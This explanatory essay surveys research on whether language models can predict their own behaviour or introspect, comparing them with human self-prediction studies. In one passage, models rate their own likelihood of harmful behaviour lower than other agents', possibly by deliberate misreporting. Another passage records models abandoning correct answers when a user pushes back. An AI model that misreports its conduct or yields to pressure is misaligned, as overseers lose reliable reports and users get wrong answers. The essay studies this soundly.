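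Predictions are easier to check than explanations, because the researcher can compare them with what later happens. In a study that Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published in 2000, 83% of students said they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale, and on average they expected 56% of other students to do so. Only 43% bought one. The students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and others by 13, so they apparently had a fair idea of how students behave but did not apply it to themselves.

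This compares averages, so it can't show whether a student knows something about herself that distinguishes her from other students. Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl tested that in 2008. Participants and people close to them rated how often the participant did various everyday things, and a portable device recorded samples of sound from the participant's life over four days. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the participants overall, but each group was more accurate about some kinds of behaviour, so people did know some things about themselves that others did not. But the participants had watched themselves for years, and memory alone could explain this advantage.

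### Language models that predict their own answers

A language model can't read its own weights, which determine its answers, because they are not part of the text it receives. But researchers can compare its predictions about itself with those of an outsider given the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B.

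They asked a model what it would do if it received a certain prompt. To stop it from simply answering the prompt, they asked for a property of the answer, such as its second letter. For example, if the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to respond at once, without writing out any reasoning. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the first model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, each in the form of a question about a prompt and the correct property of its answer.
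2. Train a second model on the same kind and number of examples about the first model.
3. Test both on six sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After training, the results were as follows.

| Model whose behaviour is the target | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
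| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not tell it how it would now answer. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would more likely have kept predicting the old behaviour.

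They suggest self-simulation as the explanation. A network's layers process a prompt one after another, so the early layers could work out the answer the model would give and the later ones could find its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a long answer, the main character of a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. A model writes a review one token at a time and runs through all its layers for each token. If it has to predict something about the review immediately, it has only one run, so it can't simulate the whole text.

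Self-simulation can answer some questions with little computation and without information about the model's weights. It works only when the answer itself takes little computation, so it is consistent with the proof that no predictor can be right about every program. Binder and colleagues did not observe the simulation inside the network, and they acknowledge that anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can give it the prompt.

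### Whether the models have privileged access

A reasoner with no special access to itself can still predict its own behaviour better than an outsider does. If two people each guess how both of them would finish a sentence, and each always answers with what she would write herself, each will predict herself perfectly and the other less well. The gap depends on how different they are, so a fair test for special access needs an outsider who is very similar to the reasoner being predicted.

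Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used such outsiders. They tested 21 models whose weights are public, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For each model they measured two things:

- **Direct preference.** They took two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and calculated how much more probable the model considered the first than the second.
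- **Stated preference.** They asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, using eight different wordings.

If a model has access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match a near-twin's. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing every pair of models on the 294 sentence pairs that caused the most disagreement. A model's stated preferences matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but once the researchers accounted for this similarity, the preferences matched the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same for 4,000 questions about which of two words should come next, half of them in nonsense or random text where neither word was correct.

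All the correlations between stated and direct preferences for grammar were weak, at 0.25 or less, so a small advantage would have been hard to detect. The models also had no special training, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly before they were trained. Both results could therefore be right, since training might teach a model to use information about its next answer that it would otherwise ignore. But Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar their models were.

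In a second 2025 study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection if it gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than an outsider could get it with the same amount of computation or less. They contrast this with a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on her, and correctly reports that she has a fever. She has learned about her own body, but anyone who could see the thermometer would have learned the same thing.

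They tested the definition on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They did no better than chance at judging sentences from clearly high and clearly low settings, and they judged their own sentences no better than other models did.

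This shows that a plausible self-report can come entirely from the text. It is weaker evidence about access in general, because the temperature is applied after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network can detect it only from the words already chosen. The earlier success at self-simulating a short answer may also not count as introspection under the definition, because an outsider who gives the model the original prompt can read off the second letter for about as much computation as the model's own prediction takes. However, Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues as having found evidence of privileged access.

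Studies from 2026 still disagree. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without any special training on 796 questions. In one task, for example, a model had to predict a particular word of its answer, and in another it had to recognise which of five similar questions had produced a response. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But Naphade and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models give different answers. On such tasks, a model that reports its own answer will look good at predicting itself and bad at predicting others. Using near-twins solves this problem.

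They also asked models to guess, without reasoning, what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's guesses were closer to its considered decisions than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. This suggests that a model can sometimes anticipate the result of a long calculation without doing it. Part of the improvement could come simply from the guesses being less confident, because the measure they used penalises confident errors heavily.

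*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test like that of Binder and colleagues, but with the opposite result. The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how a change to a prompt would affect their behaviour. Training helped considerably, including on prompts from a new source. But each model was equally good at judging claims about the other after training on the same data. The training had taught each one how a particular model behaves, whether or not that model was itself.

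### Predicting a habit

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their general behavior rather than their next answer, for example how often they would lie under pressure or misuse a tool. They tested six smaller models and three recent ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran each recent model with and without reasoning.

In one of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests, a model answers exam questions correctly and a user then tells it that it is wrong. They measured how often the model gave up its correct answer in each school or university subject, and asked it to predict this. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions gave no information about where it was more likely to give in. The average of the other models' measured rates, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's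 actual rates across subjects.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, averaged over all the tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 would mean they had no relation to it.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
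| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both had a record of the model's past behaviour, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

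The lack of an advantage is informative only where models behave differently. Models were nearly alike in which subjects they found difficult, with only about 4% of the reliable variation specific to the model. That share was as high as 97% in some tests where models carried out tasks with tools, so there was much a model could have known about itself. But in those tests a model saw only the opening situation before predicting what it would do over a long interaction, which is hard for any predictor.

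The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The students in Epley and Dunning's study made a similar error about buying flowers. The models' error may not have the same cause, since developers train models to deny that they would do harmful things, and Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

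One possible reason a model might predict its next word but not its habits is that the information that determines the next word is present while the model processes the prompt. No single computation contains how often the model gives in over hundreds of different conversations. To find that out by self-simulation, the model would have to run through a large sample of those conversations, which it isn't given time to do.

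A model also needs to predict its own success when it decides whether to attempt a task, spend longer on it or pass it to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model tested was overconfident when it used a task description to estimate its chance of completing a command-line task. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models had some sense of difficulty, since they gave lower estimates for the harder set, but those estimates were still too high. The reported figures don't include estimates from any outside predictor, so they can't show whether another model would have predicted a model's success more accurately than the model itself did.

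### A learned self-model and an interpreted program

Some robots learn a model of their own bodies. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites several that continually adjust such a model using sensor data, beginning with a 2006 project by Josh Bongard and colleagues. Their four-legged robot moved its motors, compared how its body tilted with the tilt predicted by various possible body plans, and kept the plans that fitted best. It then used the result to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot learned a new model and found another way to walk.

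The robot's self-model was a guess that fitted the evidence so far, made without reading its control program. Someone who has guessed the pattern of the odd-or-even sum program from its outputs has the same kind of knowledge. If the programmer adds a line that reverses the answer when n is a million, the guesser will get that case wrong, but someone with the code can find the line by reading it.

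It can be hard to tell what kind of self-knowledge produced a correct answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly selected preferences. A model might learn, for instance, to weight a flat's size three times as heavily as its view. The training included only choices, not the weights themselves. After further training in accurate self-report, the preferences the models described in new domains correlated at about 0.75 with their real ones. Untrained models could not guess the weights, so the information must have come from something the models had learned.

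This is strong evidence that a model can describe something about itself that it has never read. But learning to make the choices could have created a stored fact, such as "I care most about size", which the model can retrieve without monitoring how it chooses. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic draws a similar distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than one another, which he attributes to each model's access to the concepts it has learned, but he does not think these results show that a model is aware of how it processes information.

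A stored self-description can become wrong when the system changes, and learning the description can itself cause the change. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Repeating the process might eventually produce a model that describes itself correctly, but each round of training could change its behaviour again. Someone who interprets a network from outside avoids this problem, because reading the weights does not change them.

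An interpretation can also cover inputs that nobody has tried. The proof that Gross and colleagues checked with 34 million operations puts an upper bound on the number of mistakes over all 16.8 million inputs. Llama's correct predictions about its own answers provide no such bound for prompts outside the test, and the robot's model of its legs gives no information about movements unlike those the robot has made.

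Even so, a perfect understanding of the control program could not have replaced the robot's self-model. The program's text did not change when the robot lost part of its leg, so only new sensor data could reveal that walking now required different movements.
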